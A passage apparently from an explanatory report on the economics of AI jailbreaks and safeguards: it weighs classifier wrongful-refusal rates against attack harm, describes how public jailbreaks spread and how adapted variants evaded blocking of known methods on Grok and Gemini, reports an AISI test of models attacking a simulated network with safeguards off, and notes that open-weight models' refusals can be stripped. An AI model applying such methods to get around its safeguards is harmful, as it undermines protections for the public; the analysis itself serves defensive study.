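- **Hand-written rules.** Simple checks can restrict when the system acts on a prediction.
- **Regular retraining.** An attack that took weeks to prepare may fail against the next version.
- **Audits and customer checks.** Experts can relabel a random sample of inputs to estimate the attack rate, and staff can investigate customers whose use doesn't fit their stated purpose.

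These measures reduce the number of attacks or the value of each success, but the model stays vulnerable. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported cases and concluded that robust models helped most when thieves had already stolen data that made white-box attacks possible, or when the company had to give users a copy of the model that they could study, as antivirus companies do.

A similar calculation supports using safeguard classifiers, because they wrongly refuse so few requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a serious attack and the classifier stops 95% of these. If it refuses 0.05% of requests and all of those refusals are mistakes, it refuses about 53 legitimate requests for every attack it stops. The classifier is then worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 53 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the attack would have to do more than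 400 times as much harm. An attack that obtains help with a biological weapon would easily meet either threshold.

### Shared methods and single successes

A jailbreak can spread after one person has found it. The ten-minute result in AISI's comparison took so little time because the method was already public. The effort needed to discover a jailbreak may therefore protect a model only until someone publishes a working method. CNAS proposes that governments judge a jailbreak's severity partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

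Developers can limit this spread by blocking known methods. Timm and colleagues expected this to make exact copies of public jailbreaks less effective, so they adapted the underlying techniques instead. Their results for Grok and Gemini suggest that blocking exact copies leaves many close variants available.

Raising the cost of a jailbreak from $58 to $14,200 on one model does little to stop an attacker who can get equally useful help from a less protected one. A strong safeguard is therefore most valuable on a model whose abilities no poorly protected model can match.

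As models become more capable, a successful jailbreak also becomes more valuable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI had models attack a simulated company network with their safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the target systems at a median cost of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error made the attack easier, so the test does not show that real company networks could be compromised as cheaply. But a safeguard that takes seven hours to break may deter fewer attackers on a more capable model.

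Comparing an attacker's gain with the cost of an attack is least reassuring when the attacker wants to cause mass casualties, since such a person may spend everything they have. Suppose 1,000 such people each have an independent 0.1% chance of getting the help they need. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A safeguard that makes each person 40 times less likely to succeed lowers this to about 2.5%. But if all 1,000 try again every month with the safeguard in place, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 26%.

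Delay helps against these attackers only if the developer uses the time to find and block the attack method, ban the people involved or alert the authorities. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot use most of these responses. According to AISI, users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its safeguard classifiers, and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.
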